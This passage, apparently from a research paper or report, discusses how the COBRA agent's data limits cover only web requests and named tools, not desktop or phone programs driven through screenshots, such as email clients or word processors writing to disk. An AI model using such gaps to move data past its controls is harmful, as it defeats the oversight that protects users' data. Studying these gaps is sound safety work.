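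Desktop and phone programs are harder because they generally have no web page where an operator could put the labels. COBRA can operate them through screenshots, but its data limits apply only to web requests and named tools. An email program can send a message through a different protocol, and a word processor can write directly to disk. Zingrillo and colleagues found no common interface across such programs that shows what an action means and which data it uses.
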